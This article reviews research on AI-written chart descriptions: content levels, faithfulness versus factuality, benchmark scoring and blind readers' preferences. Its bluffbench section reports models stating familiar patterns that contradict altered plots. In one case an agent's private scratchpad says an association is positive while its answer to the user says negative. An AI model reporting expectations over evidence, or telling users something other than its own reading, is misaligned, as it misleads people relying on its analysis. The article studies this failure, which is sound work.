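# Telling what a chart supports from what the model adds in AI-written chart descriptions

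## What can a chart support, and what has to come from elsewhere?

A chart description puts the content of a chart into words. It may appear beside the chart as a caption, or in the code of a web page as alt text, which screen readers speak aloud to people who cannot see the image. Such descriptions have been scarce. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) found that the websites of FiveThirtyEight, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* usually had none. Multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, can now write them on request, and often mix statements about the chart with statements about the world behind it.

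A model that describes charts may receive more than the image. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (Eliza and Rahman, 2026) tested three multimodal models on 102 charts, using a prompt with slots for the image, the title and axis labels, the data table, alt text, human-written captions, the nested outline that a screen reader steps through, and a story about the data by a domain expert. If an item was missing, a marker filled its slot. Everything the model receives about a chart is the *supplied evidence*, and everything in it except the image is the *chart context*. Anything else the description asserts comes from what the model learned in training.

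A *claim* is one statement in a description that a reader can judge on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) starts from a similar unit, the "standalone proposition", which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is fixed. "The museum's visitor numbers fell in 2019" is a claim, but "It fell again the next year" is not, because a reader can't judge it without knowing what fell and when. A single sentence can hold more than one claim. If the description adds "because the main hall closed", it also makes a claim about the cause, and a chart of visitor numbers can support only the claim about the numbers.

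### Four levels of content

Lundgard and Satyanarayan sort the sentences of chart descriptions into four levels by content, and each level requires different material.

| Level | Content | Example | What it takes to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Construction | Chart type, title, axes, labels, colours | The vertical axis shows mortality rate, from 0 to 15% | The chart's specification or its image |
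| 2. Statistics | Extremes, averages, correlations, comparisons between points | COVID-19 mortality is highest in the 80+ age range | The specification or the data behind the chart |
| 3. Perceived trends | Overall shapes, patterns, exceptions | Big Tech share prices fluctuate but rise over time, apart from an extreme drop in 2008–2009 | The drawn chart and common knowledge |
| 4. Context | Causes, events, social and political background | The financial crisis of 2007–2008 caused the drop | Knowledge of the context and expertise in the subject |

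The two researchers developed the levels using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories by repeatedly sorting their material. They began with 330 descriptions by students in a graduate class and with their own descriptions of 20 charts, and changed the categories whenever a sentence fitted none of them. To test the result on a larger set, they recruited 120 people online and asked each to describe five charts, drawn at random from 50 bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. This gave 582 descriptions containing 2,147 sentences. Both researchers labelled every sentence independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

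Level 3 made up the largest share of the sentences, at 42.9%, followed by level 2 at 35.1%. Level 4 made up 12.9%, or roughly 277 sentences, so people, like models, bring outside knowledge to charts. But that share reflects how the survey was set up. In a pilot, people left to themselves had often done little more than repeat the title and axis labels, so the main survey gave participants ready-made level 1 sentences (the remaining 9.1%) and told them to write about something other than the chart's basic elements. The corpus therefore doesn't show how often people would add context unprompted.

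Lundgard and Satyanarayan call levels 1 and 2 "perceiver-independent". A program that has the chart's specification and data can fill in a template such as "the highest value is X" without anyone looking at the picture. Working from the image alone is harder. In 2021, software could sometimes pick out the tallest bar this way, but finding the mean of a scatter of points was much more difficult. Level 3 needs a perceiver of some kind, since somebody or something has to decide that a drop counts as "extreme" or a gap as "visible". Level 4 depends on the perceiver more heavily, because it draws on knowledge that is not in the chart. In 2021 the two researchers thought that only people and a few systems built for narrow fields could write at this level, but the general-purpose models in Eliza and Rahman's study did so routinely. Blind and sighted readers differ on how welcome level 4 sentences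 are, and this difference has become a practical matter now that models write them.

### Where a sentence leaves the chart

One chart in the corpus plots the share prices of Apple, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft from 2000 to 2010. Three participants explained the fall near the end of the decade. One attributed it to the financial crisis and added the date of the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy. Another wrote that prices went down "likely due to the financial crisis". The third concluded that Google had its own crisis in 2009 because its price dropped so fast.

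All three worked from the same lines. The chart shows company names, dates and prices, so a reader can check that prices fell, when, and by how much. To explain *why* they fell, a writer needs to know that some other event happened and when, and have reason to think prices would have held up without it. None of this is in the chart. That five lines fall together is some reason to look for a shared cause, but this doesn't show what that cause is. Adding "likely" to a causal claim makes it less confident but adds no evidence for it.

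Models take the same step. Eliza and Rahman gave models an image of an Our World in Data chart of female death rates from 1933 to 2023, with no other context. Gemini 3.5 Flash attributed the spike among 65- and 80-year-olds in 2020–2021 to COVID-19. GPT-5.4 listed pandemics, severe heat, conflict and reporting disruptions as things that often go with such spikes, and added that the chart alone does not identify the cause. Gemini's explanation is very probably right, but it is a *model-introduced interpretation*, a claim about causes, consequences or meaning that rests on the model's general knowledge and not on the supplied evidence.

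Rashkin and colleagues offer a usable test for whether a source supports a claim. A claim *s* is attributable to *P*, a part of some source, if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, a chart of share prices can support "According to the chart, share prices fell sharply in 2008". It can't support "According to the chart, they fell because of a financial crisis", and most people would notice the problem at once. The test works for both prose and tables, and a table's title and other metadata count as part of the source. Trained annotators who applied it to dialogue, summaries and table descriptions reached moderate to high agreement.

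Agreement was not perfect, partly because almost every reading of a source uses a little outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text with the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To get from the text to the claim, a reader must add the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical edition. Reading "GOOG" on a chart as Google also takes outside knowledge. The boundary of what a chart supports is therefore not sharp, and it depends on what an ordinary reader can be expected to know. A description that offers a banking crisis as a cause goes well beyond that boundary.

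### Support and truth

A claim is *supported* if the supplied evidence establishes it. Both supported and unsupported claims can be true or false. Suppose a model receives a chart of monthly visits to a town museum, along with its data table and nothing else. A typing error in the table has turned March's 4,100 visits into 41,000, and the chart repeats the error, so the evidence supports a false claim about March. In November visits fell because the main hall closed for repairs. That explanation is true but unsupported, because neither the chart nor the table records the closure.

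| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "August had more visits than July." The table shows this, and the ticket office's records agree. | "March was the busiest month." The table shows this too, but only because of the typing error. |
| **Unsupported** | "Visits fell in November because the main hall closed." Nothing supplied mentions the hall. | "Visits fell in November because the museum raised its prices." Nothing supplied mentions prices, and they had not changed. |

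A reader with only the chart and the table can tell the top row from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right. After checking carefully against the chart, that reader would accept the claim about March and reject both explanations of November.

Research on text generation usually calls consistency with the source *faithfulness* and agreement with what is known about the world *factuality*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this usage but notes that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. "Hallucination" can refer to a failure of either. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage stating that water is odorless counts as a hallucination, although it is true.

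That example also shows that the bottom row of the table includes two different cases. The passage contradicts the claim about water, whereas the museum's data contain nothing about the hall. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference for answers to questions. In its notation, *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference *R* gives sufficient evidence for a claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts *c*. *R* ⊭ *c* means only that *R* doesn't give sufficient evidence for *c*, which is a weaker condition than *R* ⊨ ¬*c*. A faithfulness criterion flags an answer if it contains any claim for which *R* ⊭ *c*. The paper's factual-correctness criterion flags an answer only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. Both criteria flag a wrong answer and a correct answer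 with a false detail added, and neither flags a correct answer with nothing added. Only the faithfulness criterion flags a correct answer with a true detail that the reference doesn't support.

The wording of a judge model's prompt can greatly change how many correct answers it flags as wrong. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers from three small language models for factual correctness, then had seven models judge them, two of which had also written some of the answers. When the prompt asked about support, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers by Mistral-7B, one of the small models, and missed no real errors. When the prompt distinguished absence of support from contradiction, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17 real errors. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags on the same answers only fell from 28 to 24, so the effect depends on the judge. Cutting the elaborations from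 a set of answers while keeping the support prompt lowered the rate of wrong flags from 52.9% to 23.2%.

These were short trivia answers, not chart descriptions, and a single annotator's labels served as the ground truth. Still, a chart is like a short reference answer in that it contains very little of what is true about its subject. A judge that checks whether the chart supports each claim will probably reject much accurate background, while one that checks whether each claim is true will probably accept background that isn't in the chart.

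Many of the statements that models add without support from the chart are probably true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summarization systems add to their source is consistent with world knowledge. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defended such additions when they are factual and improve the summary. Both papers study news-style text, and neither establishes how often models are correct about the causes of what a chart shows.

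### Why the level does not settle the source

For a bare chart, the four levels work roughly as a ranking of evidence, with the first three inside the chart and the fourth outside it. The ranking no longer holds when a model receives other material or has a memory of its own.

Eliza and Rahman's corpus includes a survey chart of social and economic worries, on which 63% of respondents name finding a job and 37% the environment. One of the human-written captions supplied with it is filed as level 2, which covers statistics, but it also calls the high rank of the environment surprising and appeals to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological theory that treats food and safety as more basic than other human wants. An explanation in these terms is level 4 content, but a model that repeats it is restating its input. When the models received the caption and the data without the image, Gemini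 3.5 Flash linked the figure for jobs to Maslow, while GPT-5.4 wrote that the supplied material did not support the caption's remark. Both responses are defensible, because the caption supports the claim but the survey data do not. Similarly, a cause given in one of the expert-written stories that accompany the Our World in Data charts is supplied evidence, even though no bar or line shows it.

The reverse case is harder to spot. Suppose a model sees only the picture of the death-rate chart and gives a figure for India's infant death rate in 1950, which is a level 2 statement. The model may have estimated the figure from the height of the line or recalled it from published statistics, and the sentence would read the same either way. Predictions also appear at several levels. Lundgard and Satyanarayan place a forecast at level 2 if someone computes a future share price from the data, at level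 3 if it extends a visible trend, and at level 4 if it draws on political intuition, as with the outcome of an election. Even the computed forecast is for a date that the chart's data doesn't cover.

The supplied evidence is also sometimes inconsistent. A scatter plot of penguins in Eliza and Rahman's corpus is drawn from a table of 344 birds, two of which lack a measurement and do not appear on the plot. GPT-5.4, given the image and the full context, reported 342 birds, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash, given only the context. Both 342 and 344 are level 2 counts. The plot supports 342 and the table supports 344, so a checker who consults only one will mark a sound claim based on the other as an error.

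## Is an added interpretation an error or a service?

When Gemini attributed a spike in death rates to COVID-19, it added a cause that the chart did not show. Researchers who evaluate chart descriptions disagree about how to score such a sentence. Some count anything that isn't in the chart as an error, while others expect a description to explain the chart and lower its score if it doesn't. Papers on both sides cite the needs of blind readers, and they rely on the same study of 30 blind and 90 sighted people.

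### Outside information as a fault

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sorted the errors in machine-written chart captions into seven types. Their examples refer to a Pew Research Center chart of turnout among white, Latino and Asian voters in US midterm elections from 1986 to 2014.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | Asian turnout was 20.4% in 1990 |
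| Label | A name or category | Asians had the highest turnout across the years |
| Trend | The direction of a change | Turnout rose overall |
| Magnitude | The size of a change | Turnout fell sharply |
| Out of context | The information isn't in the chart at all | Vietnamese voters had the highest turnout among Asians |
| Nonsense | The sentence has no meaning | A string of stray symbols |
| Grammar | The syntax | "The turnout rates are decrease overall" |

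The researchers treat grammar errors as a fluency problem and the other six types as factual errors. They ran six systems on 100 charts from each of two collections, one of them Pew's. Screened crowd workers then checked 5,323 sentences in 1,187 captions to create a dataset called CHOCOLATE. The workers found a factual error in about 52% of the sentences and 82% of the captions. The caption rate is higher because one bad sentence fails the whole caption. On the Pew charts, GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time, got 82% of its sentences right but only half of its captions. These rates are for 2023 systems, but the out-of-context category still matters.

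On a strict reading, that category covers every interpretation the model adds, because it applies to any information that "does not exist at all" in the chart. The paper also uses "factuality" to mean consistency with the chart, so a correct remark about COVID-19 would count as a factual error.

Much of what the workers put in this category was probably cruder than accurate background information. The systems trained specially for charts made more out-of-context errors on the Pew charts, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the complicated layouts confused them. To train an automatic checker, the researchers made artificial examples of the error by pairing a chart with a sentence about a different chart. The 82% therefore can't be used to estimate how often models of that time added causes unprompted.

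The category can also miss unsupported claims about things the chart does show, because the written instructions told workers to look for concepts that are not present in the chart. Suppose a chart shows a museum's ticket price and number of visitors. "Visits fell because the price rose" introduces no new concept, but the chart can't establish the cause. A worker who looked only for new concepts would not flag the sentence.

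Leaving interpretation out is a milder policy than counting it as an error. In *VisText*, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) collected captions for 12,441 charts. A program wrote the sentences about each chart's construction, and crowd workers, who were told not to draw on background knowledge, added trends and patterns. The researchers later sorted the statements in 230 of the crowd workers' captions by level. About 95% were at level 2 or 3, and none was at level 4. In the 2021 survey behind the four levels, which gave no such instruction, 12.9% of sentences were at level 4. People can evidently leave context out when asked. But Tang and colleagues did not call level 4 content wrong. They noted that blind readers were split on its usefulness and left such content to future work.

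Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) give a technical argument in *ChartCap* for excluding information that isn't in the chart. Most collections of real-world charts pair each image with a caption from the article around it, and the caption's author could draw on the whole article. A model trained to produce this caption from the image alone has to predict information that the image lacks, and in their view this teaches it to hallucinate. They list four earlier collections made up only of real charts, and all four have this problem.

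Lim and colleagues generated their own collection of 565,000 captions from the images alone. They started with 3.1 million images and used one model to discard diagrams and multi-part figures. Other models then extracted titles, axis ranges, trends and extremes, following a checklist for each of nine chart types, and a last model turned these notes into prose. If a chart had no title, the notes listed the title as "not specified". They report that models fine-tuned on these captions hallucinate less than the open and proprietary models they compared, and that human judges preferred the results to human-written captions from two older collections.

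One of the paper's own examples shows what information this policy removes. The original caption of a line chart explains that *U* is the "undesignability" of random structures, that *p* is the probability that a base is paired, and that the plot is based on 1,000 samples. It adds that error bars are omitted because they would be no larger than the symbols. The replacement caption describes how *U* rises with *p*, peaks and falls again, and gives the coordinates of several points, but it doesn't define *U* or *p*. The details about error bars and samples came from the people who made the chart, and those details count as "extraneous" only because the caption is judged solely against the image.

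The paper's scoring method also favors description over interpretation. A language model writes code to redraw the chart from the caption, and a program measures how closely the new chart resembles the original. Correctly explaining why a line fell doesn't raise the score, because the explanation doesn't help the model redraw the line.

### Outside information as a requirement

About six months after CHOCOLATE counted outside information as an error, *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) treated too little of it as a shortcoming. The paper examined model-written texts for 200 charts and concluded that every model, including GPT-4V, gave insufficient level 4 content. It judged the texts against the human-written summaries that accompany charts such as Pew's, which often explain a trend by its social or political background. It cites earlier research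 in which readers preferred levels 3 and 4, but acknowledges that low-level information may be useful for accessibility.

The most developed version of this standard is *ChartFI*, a benchmark from May 2026. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) hold that a good description uses domain knowledge to explain the causes and implications of what the chart shows. They took figures from arXiv preprints that had been accepted at leading venues, kept the complex ones, and ended with 896 pairs of charts and reference descriptions. GPT-5.2 drafted each description from the image, and Gemini 3.0 Pro then revised it using passages from the paper. By their own count across twelve chart types, about one in seven points in the finished descriptions is domain-specific.

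Informativeness, one of its four scores, weights each point in a description by level. The base weight *b* is 1 for construction, 6 for statistics, and 7 for both trends and context. The benchmark multiplies *b* by *e*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* is the share of the reference description at that level, and then normalizes the weights. If a seventh of the reference is context (level 4), the weight for that level is about 8.1 before normalization. A context sentence that CHOCOLATE would count as an error therefore gets the highest weight, or close to it.

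Wang and colleagues don't accept unchecked additions, though. Three of them compared the reference descriptions with the charts and source papers, and removed claims they could not verify. They also asked the people who made 441 charts to write descriptions and received 49, but rejected 6 as invalid for problems such as contextual details that nobody could infer from the chart. So the benchmark rewards context but also excludes some of it for not being in the chart. Its stated requirements have the same tension, since descriptions should interpret the chart with domain knowledge, but every claim should derive from the chart's data.

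The Faithfulness score leaves the matter open as well. After trying four ways of checking, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each description with the chart image and applied this formula:

Faithfulness = 1 − *N*<sub>error</sub> / *N*<sub>total</sub>

*N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of separate points in the description, and *N*<sub>error</sub> is the number of erroneous ones. The formula has no third category for points that the chart neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a description makes 20 points, of which the chart supports 15 and contradicts 1, while the other 4 are about causes, which the chart doesn't cover. The score is 0.95 if the judge accepts those 4 points and 0.75 if it counts them as errors. The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 0.73 and 0.95, so how the judge treats such points could affect the score about as much as the choice of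 model.

Another part of the benchmark does address the boundary. The judge rates "etiological explanation", the explanation of causes, on a five-point scale. To score well, a description must give plausible explanations grounded in the field and clearly separate interpretations supported by evidence from speculation.

| Model | Faithfulness (maximum 1) | Etiological explanation (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
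| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 2.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.947 | 2.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.871 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.864 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 2.38 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 1.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.735 | 2.01 |

The benchmark rates five aspects of how well a description uses domain knowledge, and all seven models did worst on this one. The judge's ratings followed those of human experts fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79 on a sample of 80 descriptions. But the criterion combines two questions, so a low rating may mean that a model offered few explanations, that it offered poor ones, or that it presented guesses as findings. Wang and colleagues draw the first conclusion, that models rarely explain what a chart shows. Their prompt may be partly responsible, because they told the models to write a one-paragraph description of at least 150 words without mentioning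 causes or the need to mark speculation.

The argument for giving context so much weight also depends on the reader being able to see the chart. Wang and colleagues reason that charts are good at showing numbers and text is good at interpreting them, so a description that repeats the axis labels wastes effort and makes readers switch back and forth between chart and text. This is sensible advice for sighted readers, but a blind reader can't see the axis labels, so describing them isn't repetition.

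### What blind and sighted readers preferred

Lundgard and Satyanarayan tested these preferences in the same 2021 paper that introduced the four levels. They recruited 90 sighted readers through an online platform and 30 blind readers through friends and Twitter. For each of 15 charts, they assembled four short texts, each containing one level of content, from sentences people had written in their earlier survey. They added an irrelevant fifth text to catch anyone who wasn't reading. Readers received the texts unlabelled and in random order, and ranked them from least to most useful for describing the chart. The researchers deliberately left "useful" undefined. They told blind readers that a screen reader could not access the chart.

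Sighted readers ranked levels 3 and 4 as most useful and levels 1 and 2 as least useful. Blind readers ranked levels 2 and 3 as most useful and levels 1 and 4 as least useful, though they agreed with each other less than the sighted readers did. In both groups the differences between levels were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) and did not vary significantly with the chart's type, topic or difficulty. Each group completed 450 rankings, since the blind readers each ranked all 15 charts and the sighted readers 5. Most of the blind readers' rankings placed level 1 last, but 101 of them (22%) placed it first.

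In written comments, 19 of the 30 blind readers insisted that descriptions should leave out the author's interpretations, context and editorializing. One wanted the information "simply laid out, not peppered with subjective commentary", and objected to "presumptions or guesstimates". Another asked for time to interpret the numbers before reading an analysis, an objection to the order more than to the analysis itself. Of the 90 sighted readers, 37 said the most useful descriptions told a story or offered deeper insight, and only 4 said explicitly that a description should exclude level 4 content.

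Part of this difference may come from what each group could already get from the chart. Sighted readers can see the basic facts, so a text that repeats them adds little. For a blind reader, a text with only level 4 content gives the causes of a pattern the reader hasn't been told about. A forced ranking of separate texts therefore partly measures what readers are missing, and a text could rank low even if readers would welcome its content alongside the basic facts. Twelve of the blind readers did say that the best description would combine levels. But missing information can't account for the comments of the 19, who objected to interpretation itself.

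The sample was small and leaned towards people comfortable with data. Most of the blind readers had a bachelor's degree, and on average they rated their understanding of data visualization at 6.3 out of 7. Readers with less experience of data might want more explanation or be more easily misled by it. The participants also judged text written by people, years before general-purpose models began to write chart descriptions.

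Later papers have cited these results for opposite conclusions. *ChartFI* cites the 2021 study and *VisText* to support the claim that both sighted and visually impaired readers prefer descriptions enriched with "contextual and semantic information". If "contextual" means level 4, the rankings contradict this claim for blind readers, and *VisText* doesn't support it either. *VisText* says that both groups strongly prefer complex trends and patterns (level 3), but that blind readers are split on level 4.

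*A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026), by contrast, reports that readers often consider level 4 the least useful content because they prefer facts to background. This is closer to the rankings, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same 30 blind readers. The survey also doesn't mention how often they ranked level 1 last. *Chart4Blind* (2024), which presents a tool for making line charts accessible, adds a little separate support for level 3. Blind and visually impaired participants in its user studies favoured more detail about trends and patterns, though this result has no bearing on causes.

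### What marking the source can settle

In Eliza and Rahman's study, the prompt told models to label each claim DIRECT if the input stated it, DERIVED if the model worked it out from the input, or SPECULATIVE if it came from general knowledge. The prompt also encouraged interpretation. It described the model as an assistant that explains the real-world significance of data to blind and low-vision users, and it ruled out visual details such as colour because these users "need to know what the data means". The reader study only partly supports that premise. In their conclusions, though, Eliza and Rahman recommend keeping interpretations visibly separate from statements that the chart supports, with either a citation or a note that no supporting evidence is available.

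Such a label addresses the most reasonable argument for the strict standard, that readers may mistake background for chart content. "According to the chart, COVID-19 caused the spike" fails Rashkin and colleagues' attribution test. "Deaths rose sharply in 2020–2021; from general knowledge, COVID-19 is the likely cause" doesn't attribute the explanation to the chart. CHOCOLATE's definition would still count the second sentence as an error, but a small amendment could limit the category to outside information presented as the chart's own. *ChartFI*'s criterion for explanations already calls for a clear boundary. Both standards could then fault unmarked background without treating marked background as unfaithful.

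They would still disagree about whether to include it. Labelling commentary doesn't remove it, and a person using a screen reader has to listen to the label as well. Putting interpretation at the end would help the reader who wanted to see the numbers first more than labelling it would. Tang and colleagues start with a chart's construction and then turn to statistics and trends, citing the National Center for Accessible Media's guidelines for describing graphics. Interpretation could come after these, or only on request. Some of the *VisText* models already let a user choose construction, statistics with trends, or both, and training them to do this did not significantly change their performance. Lundgard and Satyanarayan likewise suggest letting blind readers customize and combine the levels. A fourth setting for context would suit both the 19 who wanted none and anyone who does want it.

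Labels also don't show whether the background is true. SPECULATIVE doesn't mean false, as Eliza and Rahman point out, so a correct explanation and a mistaken one would get the same label. Labels don't show whether the background is worth reading, either. *ChartFI* rates this separately, with lower scores for accurate but unnecessary material that obscures the main findings.

Lim and colleagues' argument is about training, so labeling the finished description does not answer it. If captions full of unsupported detail teach models to invent, the training captions have to change. Lim and colleagues removed the detail, but it could instead be marked in the training data so that a model can learn to distinguish it from what the chart supports. Marking it would keep the meaning of *U* and *p* in the caption.

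Any agreement based on labels also depends on the labels being right and on readers finding them useful. In Eliza and Rahman's study, the models labelled their own claims. The researchers did not validate the labels independently or test the descriptions with blind or low-vision readers, so their results can't show whether a label would have satisfied the 19 readers who wanted no interpretation in 2021.

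## Why does a model's prior knowledge enter what it says about a chart?

Whether a source label is right depends partly on how outside knowledge got into the sentence. A model brings *prior knowledge*, meaning whatever it learned in training, to every chart. This knowledge can either add to the evidence or replace it. For example, if a plot shows that larger diamonds cost more, a model that writes "price rises with size, because large stones are rare" has reported the pattern and added a cause. If someone alters the data so that larger diamonds cost less and the model still writes "price rises with size", it has replaced the evidence with its expectation and presented that expectation as something read from the plot.

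### Adding to the evidence

Training data probably explain part of why models add causes to chart descriptions. A model trained on charts paired with captions from the surrounding article, as in the collections that Lim and colleagues criticize, could learn that a reason often follows the description of a falling line. Users also ask for reasons. Someone who asks what a chart means wants more than a list of values, and Eliza and Rahman's prompt explicitly asked for real-world significance.

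The evidence for this account is uneven. A researcher can easily test the effect of the request by changing the prompt and counting what changes in the output. Instructions seem to matter at least for people, since Tang and colleagues' crowd workers left context out when told to.

The part about training is closer to conjecture. Lim and colleagues' models hallucinated less after training on captions written from the image alone, which fits the account. But those captions also followed a checklist for each chart type, so the improvement may not come from leaving out explanations, and "hallucination" includes misread values as well as added causes. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same captions, one with the explanatory sentences and one without, and count the causes each copy adds. Human feedback in training may also encourage models to add context, if the people who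 rate their answers share the preferences of the sighted readers in the 2021 study, but this is also conjecture.

Some of this added knowledge is useful. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, argue that a model can't analyze data properly if it ignores axis labels and everything it knows about the subject. They want a model to use its knowledge to question a suspicious plot, and to use the plot to correct its beliefs. In their tests, models were bad at using plots to correct their beliefs until recently.

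### Replacing the evidence

Sara Altman and Simon Couch work at Posit, a company that sells data-analysis tools. They came across the problem while building an agent, which is a model that can run code and look at the results. Couch and Altman (2026), in *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, explain that they only wanted to check whether the agent could see its own plots. They asked it to plot horsepower against fuel efficiency using *mtcars*, a well-known dataset about cars that comes with the programming language R. Powerful cars generally get fewer miles per gallon, so the points normally slope downwards. Before the agent started, the researchers secretly replaced each car's horsepower:

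new horsepower = highest horsepower in the dataset − original horsepower

This reverses the order of the cars and keeps the distances between them, so a correlation of *r* becomes −*r*. The points now sloped upwards, but the agent reported a strong negative association.

Couch and Altman first suspected that the image wasn't reaching the model. To test this, they had the agent run code that drew between three and ten dots, with the number and colour chosen at random. The code drew three cyan dots, and the agent described them correctly. It could not have got that answer from prior knowledge, so the model was receiving the images.

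Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, turned the trick into a test called bluffbench. A model writes code for a plot, receives the image and says what it shows. The test now has three conditions:

| Condition | Data | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Known datasets | Public datasets such as *mtcars*, *diamonds* and *iris*, secretly altered | A pattern that contradicts the familiar one |
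| Invented data | New data with suggestive names, such as study hours and exam scores | A pattern that contradicts what the names suggest |
| Baseline | New data with neutral names, such as *x* and *y* | A pattern the model has no reason to expect or doubt |

The first version had 11 known datasets and 13 invented ones, and each model completed every case three times. In Posit's summary of the November 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored below 10% on known datasets, between 50% and 65% on invented data, and between 67% and 85% on baselines.

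The invented data are closer to ordinary work, where a dataset is new but its column names suggest a result. In one case, exam scores bear almost no relation to study time, except that students who study for about 20 to 25 hours a week do much better than everyone else. All three models identified this group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that more study went with "slightly better scores on average", a trend that Couch and Altman say the data essentially lack. One answer can therefore combine a pattern from the plot with one from the model's prior knowledge.

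By January 2026, Altman and Couch had tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 100%, 92% and 85% on the baselines. But when they inverted the relationship between diamond size and price, none of the three models ever reported it correctly. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, described a strong positive relationship.

The researchers tried several remedies, and Posit later published a chart of the main results for Claude Opus 4.5.

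| Remedy | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | The model first described only the visual elements, as if it knew nothing about the subject, and then interpreted the plot | 92% on invented data, no improvement on known datasets |
| Extended thinking | The model had up to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, and also wrote the memo | Some improvement on invented data, none on known datasets |
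| Model in the middle | A separate copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, described the plot for the main one | Little effect overall, no improvement on known datasets |
| Prefilled answer | The main model's answer began with the other copy's description | Higher scores, mostly because the scorer gave credit for the inserted text |

None of the first three brought the score on known datasets above about 10%. The memo's success on invented data is encouraging for chart descriptions, since most charts that people want described don't show famous datasets. But Posit's summary calls the improvement over the untreated model modest.

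### Was it a failure of vision?

In the baselines, where the names were neutral, the same models described similar patterns well. This is the main evidence against an inability to read the charts as the cause. Altman and Couch also gave the models only the image, without having them write the plotting code, and scores stayed between 87% and 100%. They acknowledge that models may have used cues other than the pattern itself, such as axis labels, but a label such as *x* doesn't show whether the points go up or down.

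The failed remedies are more direct evidence that prior knowledge affects the answer. In one test, a copy of the model described the altered plots to the main model, with instructions to ignore axis labels and outside context. The copy was fairly accurate, but the main model treated its descriptions as unreliable or didn't use them. In one log, the copy correctly described the inverted diamond prices, and the main model still reported that price rose with size. In another test, the researchers gave the agent a private scratchpad. The agent wrote in it that the association was positive, then told the user it was negative. The correct reading was already available in text, so an inability to see the plot can't explain the final answer.

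Couch and Altman suggest that models favour an analysis that seems to progress smoothly over one that is correct. This is a fair description of the transcripts, but bluffbench records only what models write, so it can't show how a model arrives at the expected answer instead of the correct one shown in the chart.

### How the scores have changed

Models have become much better at this test. Posit's June 2026 update lists each model that set a new record on the known datasets:

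| Model | Release | Score on known datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

These percentages are based on few cases. All six match whole numbers of correct answers out of 33, the total if 11 datasets were each run three times, so 9% would be three correct answers and 73% would be 24. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the top two models differ by only two answers. Almost all of Claude Fable 5's failures came on cases where a safety filter had classed the request as biology and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's own ability on the test may be higher than 73%.

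There are also reasons for caution. The test uses one plotting tool and a plain request, whereas a real agent may interpret a plot hundreds of turns into a conversation. Posit had also published the test and several articles about it, so the training data for newer models may include them. Posit has a commercial interest in the results. In the same update, it reports that three of four model settings were more accurate on invented data with its own product, Posit Assistant, than with a minimal set-up, and that the fourth was about equally accurate with either. Anyone can rerun bluffbench because it is open source, but the software that assembles Posit Assistant's prompts is not open source.

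In July 2026, Posit described a successor, bluffbench2. The researchers first tried the old trick in longer, more realistic sessions, where it mostly no longer worked. Posit takes this as some reassurance that newer models had not simply memorized bluffbench. The researchers then reversed the trick by asking a model to transform the data and showing it a plot with the original pattern restored. Models reliably pointed out that the plot looked as if nothing had changed.

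So the successor instead tests whether an agent mentions a subtle flaw in a plot it has made. After a few routine requests, the agent makes a plot with a flaw of the kind real data can have, such as readings from a stuck sensor, two swapped columns, or missing values filled in along a straight line. It gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the highest score, 16%.

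Posit attributes most of the failures behind this low figure to vision, rather than to models going back to reporting what they expect, because models usually did report the flaws when the researchers made them slightly more obvious. Fitted lines may also have had an influence. Models sometimes drew a straight one through the points without being asked, and those that did were much less likely to notice the flaw. The line may have covered the evidence or drawn attention away from it, though the comparison doesn't establish that it caused the misses. Posit (2026) used bluffbench2 again in October to compare the running costs of its own agent with those of Claude Code and Codex, but its chart had no accuracy scores.

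### The image and the memory inside a model

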